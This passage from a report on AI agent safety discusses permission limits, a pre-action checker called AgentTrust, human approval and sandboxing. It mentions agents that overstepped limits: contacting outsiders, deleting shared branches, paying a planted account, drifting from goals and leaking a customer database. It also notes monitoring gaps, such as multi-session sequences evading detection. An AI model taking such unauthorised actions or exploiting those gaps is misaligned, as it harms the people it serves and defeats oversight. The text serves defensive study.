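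Restrictions on an agent's access and actions would have prevented several of the failures in the table. Without internet access, AISI's agent would have had no ordinary way to contact the software project's maintainers. An agent with read-only access to the shared server could not have deleted branches there, and one that could pay only existing suppliers could not have paid the planted account. A ban on buying high-emission stocks would have stopped some of the goal drift in the trading simulation, but it would not have stopped an agent from keeping the ones it already held.

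The same permission can serve both good and bad ends. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example of an agent that leaks a customer database over a connection its sandbox allows. AgentTrust therefore adds a check before each action, which can allow the action, warn, block it or send it for human review. Fixed rules do most of the checking and take milliseconds, so a trajectory-level check need not be slow. The system also looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of secrets and then sending it out. If an ambiguous action needs a language model's judgement and the model is unavailable, AgentTrust sends the action to review instead of letting it run.

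AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios, but Yang created both the system and the scenarios, so its accuracy could be lower on other people's tasks. Its record of past actions also covers only one session, so it would not detect a dangerous sequence spread across several sessions.

Human approval works best when people are rarely asked for it. Anthropic's testers, who faced frequent prompts, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A sandbox like the one OpenAI uses for Codex removes most of the prompts, and a company could ask people to approve only the irreversible actions that remain, such as payments and messages to outsiders. It could also delay these actions briefly to give a slower monitor time to check the run.

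Permissions constrain an attacker only if someone else sets them. A company can restrict its employees' agents, and an honest user can restrict their own, so permissions are well suited to guarding against drift, prompt injection and dishonest employees. The 2025 espionage group supplied its own framework and tools, so no customer-side rule would have constrained it.

A provider can still narrow authorisation, restrict tools and control the release of answers, as Sun and colleagues suggest, though these limits would also hinder honest users somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve some cyber capabilities for approved applicants. Security testers need those capabilities for the same reason attackers want them, so a provider that limits everyone by default still has to decide whose stated purpose justifies an exception.
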